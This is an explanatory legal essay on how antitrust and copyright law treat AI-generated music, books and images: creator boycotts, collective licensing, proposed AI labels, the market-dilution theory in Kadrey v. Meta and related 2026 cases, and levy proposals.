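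In the 1930s, American fashion houses lost sales to manufacturers that copied their designs and sold the copies cheaply. Copyright did not protect the designs. The houses formed a guild whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The guild sent inspectors into shops and fined members who broke its rules. Its members sold more than 60 percent of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more, so a shop that refused to cooperate lost access to much of the market. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal. It added that the boycott would have been illegal even if every state had banned the copying.

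Courts have since become less quick to condemn boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court treated boycotts as automatically illegal mostly when the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. In other cases, courts must weigh the agreement's harms and benefits. A few small services that agreed to carry only human music might therefore win in court. Spotify, Apple, Amazon and YouTube would face a far greater risk if they made the same agreement, because an artist whom all four rejected would have few other ways to reach listeners.

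Platforms and creators would need a good reason for agreeing to limit AI content. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense because it treated competition itself as the problem. Music services likewise could not defend a joint ban on AI songs by arguing that cheap songs leave human musicians with too little income. They would do better to share information about fraud, such as lists of bot accounts, and each decide how to use it.

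If services agreed to pay nothing for AI songs, they would also be fixing a price as buyers. Uploaders who lost royalties could meet the *Brunswick* requirement, because the buyers' cartel would have caused their loss.

Giella reports that Tidal's head of music, Robert Andersen, encouraged other services to follow its ban. US law does not treat similar policies as an agreement if each service adopts its own independently, but courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain asked eight film distributors to restrict cheap showings. It sent them all the same letter, which named all eight, so each knew the others had received the same request. They made similar changes, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding that they had conspired. Andersen's public appeal is much weaker evidence, but a private promise to ban AI songs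 only if Apple did the same would be legally risky.

### Freelancers who refuse together

An illustrator may refuse to license drawings to an AI company or may set any minimum fee. If a hundred illustrators agree to refuse until the company pays $50 a drawing, US law usually treats them as competing businesses fixing a price.

In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who made much of their living from court-appointed work for poor defendants, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their hourly rate. The city soon agreed to pay $35 an hour. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal without requiring proof that the lawyers had market power. It accepted that they could lobby together for higher pay. Illustrators can likewise lobby together for a law on AI training.

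Employees can bargain together because a labour exemption protects them from competition law. Hollywood screenwriters relied on it in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI. Novelists are normally not employees of their publishers, so they cannot safely do the same.

In 2022 a federal appeals court applied the exemption to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race, even though they were independent contractors. The court reasoned that they sold their labour and not a commodity. An illustrator who draws to order could make that argument more easily than a photographer who licenses finished pictures. The ruling binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and four New England states. In January 2025 the FTC adopted a policy statement that took a similar view of independent contractors, but its present chair voted against it.

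Several bills would have given creators an antitrust exemption. A 2004 bill that would have let playwrights agree on standard contract terms with producers failed. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news publishers bargain together with the largest platforms. A Senate committee approved it in September 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. The Protect Working Musicians Act, as introduced in 2023, would have helped with AI more directly by letting independent musicians negotiate jointly with streaming services and AI developers. It died in committee when that Congress ended.

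### The European Commission's 2022 guidelines

European law started from a similar position. A Dutch agreement had set minimum fees for substitute orchestra musicians, including self-employed ones. In *FNV Kunsten* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition law applied to the fees of genuinely self-employed substitutes, but not to the fees of those who worked like employees.

The Commission's guidelines of September 2022 go further. They cover people who work without an employment contract and rely mainly on their own labour. Their collective bargaining over working conditions falls outside Article 101 if, for example, they earn at least half of their work income from one customer, work alongside employees doing similar work for the same customer, or work through a digital labour platform, which organises people's work for its clients.

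For other self-employed people with little bargaining power, the Commission says only that it will not intervene against their collective agreements. This applies when they bargain with a customer that has more than €2 million in annual turnover or at least ten staff, and most AI developers that buy creative work would meet one of those thresholds. The Commission has made the same promise about collective agreements that authors and performers reach under the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The promise binds the Commission but not national courts.

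An illustrator who draws commissions for a large game studio could benefit from the guidelines, but a stock photographer's position is less certain. The guidelines exclude people whose business is merely to exploit assets they own, and licensing a picture taken five years ago may be closer to that than to work. The guidelines also deal with agreements between workers and their customers. Illustrators who agree among themselves to boycott an AI company have to show that the refusal is necessary and proportionate for reaching a collective agreement. A permanent refusal to deal would not meet that condition.

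### How licensing bodies stay within the law

Songwriters already sell their rights together through collecting societies, which license large catalogues and divide the proceeds. The American television network CBS paid two of these societies, ASCAP and BMI, a flat fee to broadcast any song in their catalogues, and challenged the arrangement as price-fixing.

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the arrangement was not automatically illegal. No single composer could sell immediate access to millions of songs, and negotiating separately for each song would be impractical. Composers also kept the right to license their songs directly, so CBS could in principle bypass the societies. Consent decrees, which are court-approved settlements with the government, require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who asks, and a judge sets the fee if the parties cannot agree.

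An AI developer that wants to train on millions of works similarly needs a single licence. The German society GEMA proposed a licence in 2024 that would take 30 percent of a developer's net income, and the Swedish society STIM launched its own licence in 2025. A society with little competition can charge a substantial price, but it has to be careful about refusing customers. EU law requires collecting societies to negotiate in good faith and use objective, non-discriminatory terms. Joint licensing can therefore make AI companies pay for human work, but it is a poor way to keep AI songs off the market.

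### A proposed label for AI music

In July 2026 two record industry trade bodies, the RIAA in the United States and IFPI internationally, proposed two labels for streaming services. "AI-generated" would apply to tracks made entirely from a text prompt and to tracks in which AI produced the lead vocal or the main instruments (Music Business Worldwide, *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*). "AI-assisted" would apply to recordings in which people perform those parts but AI supplies some other expressive elements (Mixdown, *Music industry agrees on labels for AI-generated and AI-assisted tracks*).

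Artists, record companies and distributors would apply the labels voluntarily. The proposal does not cover lyrics, compositions or cover art. The streaming services' trade association said it was watching the proposal, but did not say whether its members would use the labels.

The proposal does not affect royalties. Later that month the three major record companies and several independents, including BMG and HYBE, proposed a stricter rule for music charts. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* reports that the rule would exclude a song if there is reason to believe that it is not "substantially human made" or that its makers used an unauthorised AI service. The table compares both proposals with a hypothetical agreement among services to pay no royalties on songs labelled "AI-generated".

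| | Voluntary labels | Chart rule | Joint refusal to pay royalties (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the rule | Artists, record companies, distributors | Chart compilers | All participating services |
| Consequence for the song | Listeners see a label | No chart position | No income |
| Who gains directly | Nobody | Songs that move up the chart | Everyone else paid from the pool |
| Freedom to opt out | Yes | Compilers can decline | None if the agreement is binding |
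| Competition risk | Low | Moderate | High |

The labels are safer because each service can ignore them and listeners can still choose any song. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and access to it is available on fair terms. The labelling group could reduce its risk further by including independent musicians who use AI.

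The chart proposal is riskier because record companies would be helping to decide which of their competitors' songs count. The authorisation rule could also favour AI services that the companies have licensed themselves. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court allowed a plastic pipe maker's antitrust claim to succeed. Chart compilers would be safer if they wrote and applied the criteria themselves.

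Tying royalties to the labels would also make differences between definitions matter more. If a songwriter writes the words, plays the guitar and generates only the lead vocal with AI, the song is "AI-generated" under the industry's definition but not wholly AI-generated under Tidal's. The songwriter can explain a label to listeners, but would lose all streaming income from the song if every service refused to pay.

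### Paying for scarce work

A platform can also change what it pays for without trying to detect AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* models a platform that cannot tell human work from AI work. Each creator has a favourite type of content. They can make one work of that type by hand at a cost, generate a work with AI for free, or make nothing. The AI picks the type at random, in proportions that differ from what the audience wants.

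A work of a given type earns (p/q)^α, where p is the share of the audience that likes the type, q is the amount of that type on the platform, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a fixed share, γ, of this revenue. It earns the most when supply matches the audience's tastes.

Suppose half the audience likes portraits and half likes birds, α is 0.5, and the platform keeps half the revenue. In a balanced catalogue, each picture earns €1 before the platform takes its share. If everyone uses a generator that makes portraits 80 percent of the time, a portrait earns 79 cents and a bird picture €1.58, and total revenue falls by about 5 percent. A bird painter who spends 40 cents on a picture would receive half of €1.58, or 79 cents, and keep 39 cents. A generated picture brings in an average of 47 cents after the platform's share, so the painter uses the generator too.

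Now the platform adds a bonus of 11 cents to every bird picture. The painter earns it every time, while someone using the generator earns it on one picture in five. Painting then brings in 50.1 cents and generating 49.6, so painting becomes the better choice even though the platform never checks who used AI.

The paper concludes that a well-designed scheme can increase high-value human work, raise the platform's profit and leave cleaner data for training later AI models. In the bird example, though, the bonus would cost the platform more than it gained, because the platform would also pay it for generated birds. The scheme could pay for itself if the platform kept more of the revenue and painting cost less. It would not help portrait painters, whose work is the kind that AI oversupplies.

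One platform could normally adopt such a bonus without a competition problem. If several platforms agreed on its size, they would be fixing the price they pay suppliers. The model's weakest assumption is that people do not tell the generator what to make. Anyone who can type "a kingfisher on a branch" could collect the bonus on every picture, and the painter would lose the advantage the scheme was meant to create.

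## Does copyright law recognise the harm that competition law leaves out?

Banning AI songs from a music service does not compensate musicians who have already lost income to them. Copyright law might, but only if somebody copied the musicians' work. Developers copy music when they train a generator on it. In the United States, whether they need permission usually depends on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

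### The fourth factor

Under the Copyright Act, judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value. The first factor favours "transformative" uses, which serve a new purpose.

The fourth fair use factor considers the rights holder's loss. Copyright gives authors exclusive rights so that they can earn money from their work and have a reason to make more. Copying that takes their sales weakens that incentive, even if readers end up with cheaper books. Antitrust law protects competition, so under *Brunswick* the same loss may not qualify as antitrust injury. A private antitrust plaintiff must prove such injury, whereas in a fair use case the developer bears the burden of justifying its copying.

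But the fourth factor does not cover every loss. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that lost demand for a song counts against a parody only if the parody substitutes for the song. In the Google Books case of 2015, an appeals court gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The student finds the year in a snippet from a biography and no longer needs the book. The author loses a sale, but the loss does not count because nobody owns a historical fact.

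Courts now have to decide how copyright law should treat an author's lost sale when a reader instead buys an AI-written novel that copies nobody's text. The novel replaces the author's book in the market, as a pirated copy would, but it contains nothing the author owns.

### Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from "shadow libraries", which offer pirated copies for free, and training its Llama language models on them. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book.

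A model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' works. Authors might also lose the fees that developers would otherwise pay for training. Chhabria refused to count those fees because anyone who copies without a licence has avoided paying for one, so counting them would mean the rights holder won on this factor every time.

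The third possibility was market dilution. People could use a model to write huge numbers of competing books, none of which infringes copyright. Chhabria reasoned that an AI romance still substitutes for a human-written one if a reader buys it instead. A single similar book rarely does enough damage to matter, but people can generate millions with a language model using very little time or creativity. He expected plaintiffs to win many future cases with this theory.

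He also expected the damage to vary. Agatha Christie's readers would probably stay loyal, but a flood of AI books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Gardening guides and news reports looked more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained their models without copyrighted books, so only some of what authors lose to AI would count. Suppose a novel would sell 1,000 copies a year if nobody used AI, 850 if generators were trained only on out-of-copyright books, and 800 if they were also trained on copyrighted ones. The author loses 200 sales a year to AI, but only 50 of them because of the copying.

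### Why Meta won anyway

The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their motion for judgment. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books. In response, the authors offered little more than a brief discussion by one of their experts of press reports about AI books on Amazon.

Chhabria found that the authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, that the books competed with theirs, how many sales they had lost, or how much of the threat came from training on copyrighted works. Because he considered Meta's use highly transformative, the authors needed a decisive win on the fourth factor, but evidence that could have persuaded a jury would have been enough to avoid losing at that stage.

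The later studies of genre novels and of the stock-image marketplace fill some of these gaps, but neither identifies the generator behind each work, so neither ties a loss to one developer. They also do not estimate how well the generators would have worked without copyrighted training material. A plaintiff might ask readers to compare novels from the defendant's model with novels from a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text. But the models would probably differ in other ways, such as size, and the defendant would argue that those differences explained the result.

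### Judge Alsup and the Copyright Office

Two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models over the use of their books. He held that training was fair use, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, which could also produce an explosion of competing works. The Copyright Act, he wrote, "seeks to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition" (quoted by Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*).

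Alsup's analogy to teaching schoolchildren raises the same difficulty as the hypothetical million newly trained photographers under *Brunswick*. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, since teaching a child is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless works. That explains why the harm is larger, but not why copyright law should count it. A better answer is that the developer made copies that infringe copyright unless a defence excuses them, while pupils who read a book copy nothing. A court can reasonably consider the consequences of copying when it decides whether to excuse it.

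However, Alsup ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to build a permanent library from pirated books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, according to Contreras (2026), a law professor's overview of AI copyright cases. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review his view of dilution.

The U.S. Copyright Office had taken the opposite view in its May 2025 report on AI training. It read the fourth factor as covering any effect on the market for a work, and warned that thousands of AI romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. It also mentioned diluted royalty pools and competition from works in a similar style. Unlike Chhabria, it would count lost licence fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. The office acknowledged that dilution was "uncharted territory", and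 its report does not bind courts.

### The rulings and pending cases of 2026

Chhabria's view does not bind other judges either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that tracks AI lawsuits, points out that his remarks on dilution were dicta because Meta won for lack of evidence. At the end of September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still described dilution as an unsettled theory.

| Case | Material in dispute | Position in autumn 2026 |
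|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (federal appeals court, Philadelphia) | 2,243 summaries of points of law | Not fair use, 29 September |
| OpenAI litigation (New York) | News articles and books | Fair use motions and 56 outside briefs before the judge |
| Record companies v. Suno (Massachusetts) | Sound recordings | Fair use undecided on 30 October |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic (California) | Lyrics of 499 songs | Fair use hearings in October |

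*Ross* is the first AI training case that a US appeals court has decided, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross Intelligence, a start-up, advertised its search engine as a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, and some law firms switched to it. To train the engine, Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled that the use was not fair.

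Rights holders had tried to bring dilution into the appeal. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued in a brief that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters partly through dilution. Two music trade bodies told the court that AI songs were flooding streaming services and diluting royalty pools, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). But Ross's search engine only found passages in existing judgments, so it could not flood any market with new works. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. The ruling helps plaintiffs whose direct rivals trained on their work. It binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but none of the other cases in the table is in those states.

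The OpenAI litigation, which combines lawsuits by *The New York Times*, other publishers and authors, is the most likely to produce a ruling on dilution. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs discuss dilution. Creative industry unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists worry about losing sales on Amazon. Such a document could help show how a particular developer's model affects a particular market, which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs never showed. On the other side, the US Justice Department has filed a brief supporting fair use for AI training, according to Techdirt.

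Precedent in New York may favour OpenAI, because judges there must follow the federal appeals court that decided the Google Books case. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* says the court asks whether the new use gives the public the original's protected expression. An AI novel in the same genre as the plaintiff's usually does not. A judge who accepted dilution would have to explain why a flood of such novels calls for a different approach.

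Musicians can describe dilution more precisely than novelists, because the royalty pool lets them calculate it. But their losses so far look small, so record companies would have to rely mostly on future harm. The fourth fair use factor allows this, since courts applying it consider the potential market and what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread.

No court has yet tested that argument. Suno was still waiting for a fair use ruling in one lawsuit when it asked to pause a second, over more than 60,000 recordings (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). The judge in the lyrics case against Anthropic at first appeared open to treating AI "mash-up" lyrics as fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*), but at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).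 In November, a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims over a further 20,000 songs but let them amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### Have earlier floods made creators poorer?

Slater, a policy consultant who worked at Google until 2022, and Sinnreich, a communications professor, argue that courts should not presume that a flood causes harm. In the fifteenth century a Venetian friar complained that printers were flooding the market with cheap, indecent books and ruining good writers. Hardcover publishers later feared paperbacks, and film studios feared the video recorder. In each case the market grew. They add that a single day in 2025 brought more new music than the whole of 1989, yet investors pay more than before for many catalogues of old songs.

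Paperbacks and video recordings earned authors and studios money by giving them new ways to sell the same works, but authors whose books helped to train a model earn nothing from the AI novels it produces. Synthesizers and drum machines are a closer comparison, because they let one person do work that had needed several musicians. Valuable song catalogues are poor evidence of how lesser-known musicians fare, and Chhabria thought those musicians were most at risk. Growth in a market can also hide losses within it, as it did in the stock-image marketplace.

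Slater and Sinnreich also suggest that human work will gain value if AI produces mostly "slop", because it will be comparatively rare. That requires buyers to recognise human work, which the lack of public disclosure on Amazon makes difficult. Their warning against presuming harm is sound, but Chhabria did not presume it when he decided the case. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had no evidence of harm.

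### Does the theory protect style, or tax competition?

Copyright does not give anyone ownership of a genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep AI-assisted romances off the market if readers choose them and they do not infringe her copyright. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour broad access to their work, calls dilution "ordinary competition". R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement".

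A ruling for authors on dilution would only deny the developer a defence for copying the books. It would not let Quinn stop anyone from writing a romance or publishing an AI-generated one. The objection still has force, because some of Quinn's bargaining power over the licence would come from the threat of romances she has no right to prevent. Chhabria limits this problem by comparing the developer's model with one trained without copyrighted books, so losses that the second model would also have caused do not count.

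The rule might also spread beyond AI. Authors Alliance warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". Suppose a scholar scans 500 detective novels to study their plots and publishes a successful guide to writing them. The guide could lead to hundreds of competing novels, whose sales could count against the scholar. Chhabria answers that the harm must be substantial, and that projects of ordinary size rarely cause that much. This would probably protect the scholar, but judges would still have to decide how many competing works are too many.

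In fair use cases, courts also consider the public benefits of copying. Chhabria found that Llama would probably help people to create new works, which slightly favoured Meta. If AI books have given readers more to enjoy, as the estimates for Amazon suggest, developers can cite that as a public benefit.

### What a licence would leave unchanged

A developer that loses on fair use does not normally have to withdraw its model. Chhabria expected developers to pay for licences, perhaps through deals covering many books. After paying, they could sell the same generator, and uploaders could publish just as many novels.

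A fully licensed model could cause the same flood, and its training would give rise to no copyright claim. By Adobe's account, Firefly is close to such a model. A singer whose recordings are in neither Universal's nor Warner's catalogue would receive nothing from those labels' licences to Udio and Suno, but would still compete with the songs those generators produce.

The theory also does not cover some of the authors it is meant to protect. Chhabria worried about up-and-coming authors, but someone who publishes a first novel in 2027 has no book in the training data of a model trained in 2026. That author may lose more sales than an established one and still have no claim, because the developer copied none of their work.

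Copyright holders who can claim may receive little. The *Bartz* settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and it concerned pirated copies, not lost sales. For a novelist losing $500 a year to AI books, that payment would cover six years of losses, or fewer if a publisher took a share. Licence fees would also depend mainly on what a book adds to the model, which may be far less than what its author loses.

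Money can also stay with the companies that own the rights. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians was suing Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

### Levies and statutory payment

EU law has no general fair use defence. A 2019 directive lets companies copy works for data analysis without paying, provided they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right to refuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling on the Commission to make developers disclose which protected works they use and to ensure fair payment. It favoured voluntary collective licences for each creative sector and rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. These payments would go to the owners of works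 used in training, so they would leave out the same people as a licence under US law.

Some proposals would replace permission with a right to payment. In December 2025, a committee set up by the Indian government suggested a compulsory licence that would let developers train AI on any work they had obtained lawfully. Owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect a share of the developers' revenue and pass it on to rights holders. Owners would be certain of some payment but could not hold out for more. The law professors Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia have proposed a similar right to payment in Europe, designed to benefit creators as well as the companies that hold their rights.

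A levy on AI output would apply more widely. The law professor Martin Senftleben has suggested charging the providers of generators whose output can replace human work, whatever they trained on, and paying the money to collecting societies for social and cultural funds. Many EU countries already charge manufacturers and importers a levy on devices that people use to copy music and films, and collecting societies distribute the proceeds. Senftleben's levy would cover even a fully licensed generator, and the funds could support a first-time novelist. No one would have to prove that AI had taken any particular sale. But the levy would raise costs for people who use a generator for work that competes with nobody.

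Distributing a levy would be difficult. Suppose a 5 percent levy on €1 billion of revenue raised €50 million. An equal split among a million creators would give each €50. If a collecting society divided the money by sales or plays instead, a star with 1 percent of the market would receive €500,000, and a writer with a ten-millionth of the market would receive €5. The second method would pay most to established names, whose audiences are the least likely to switch to AI work.

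A government might also want to keep the money for its own artists, which would be easier with a cultural fund than with a right to payment under copyright law, because international treaties often entitle foreign authors and performers to equal treatment. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states could not exclude performers from outside Europe from the payment due when recordings are played in public. Under either system, whoever distributes the money would have to decide whether an author who drafts with AI counts as a human creator, and would often have to rely on the author's own account of how the book was written.
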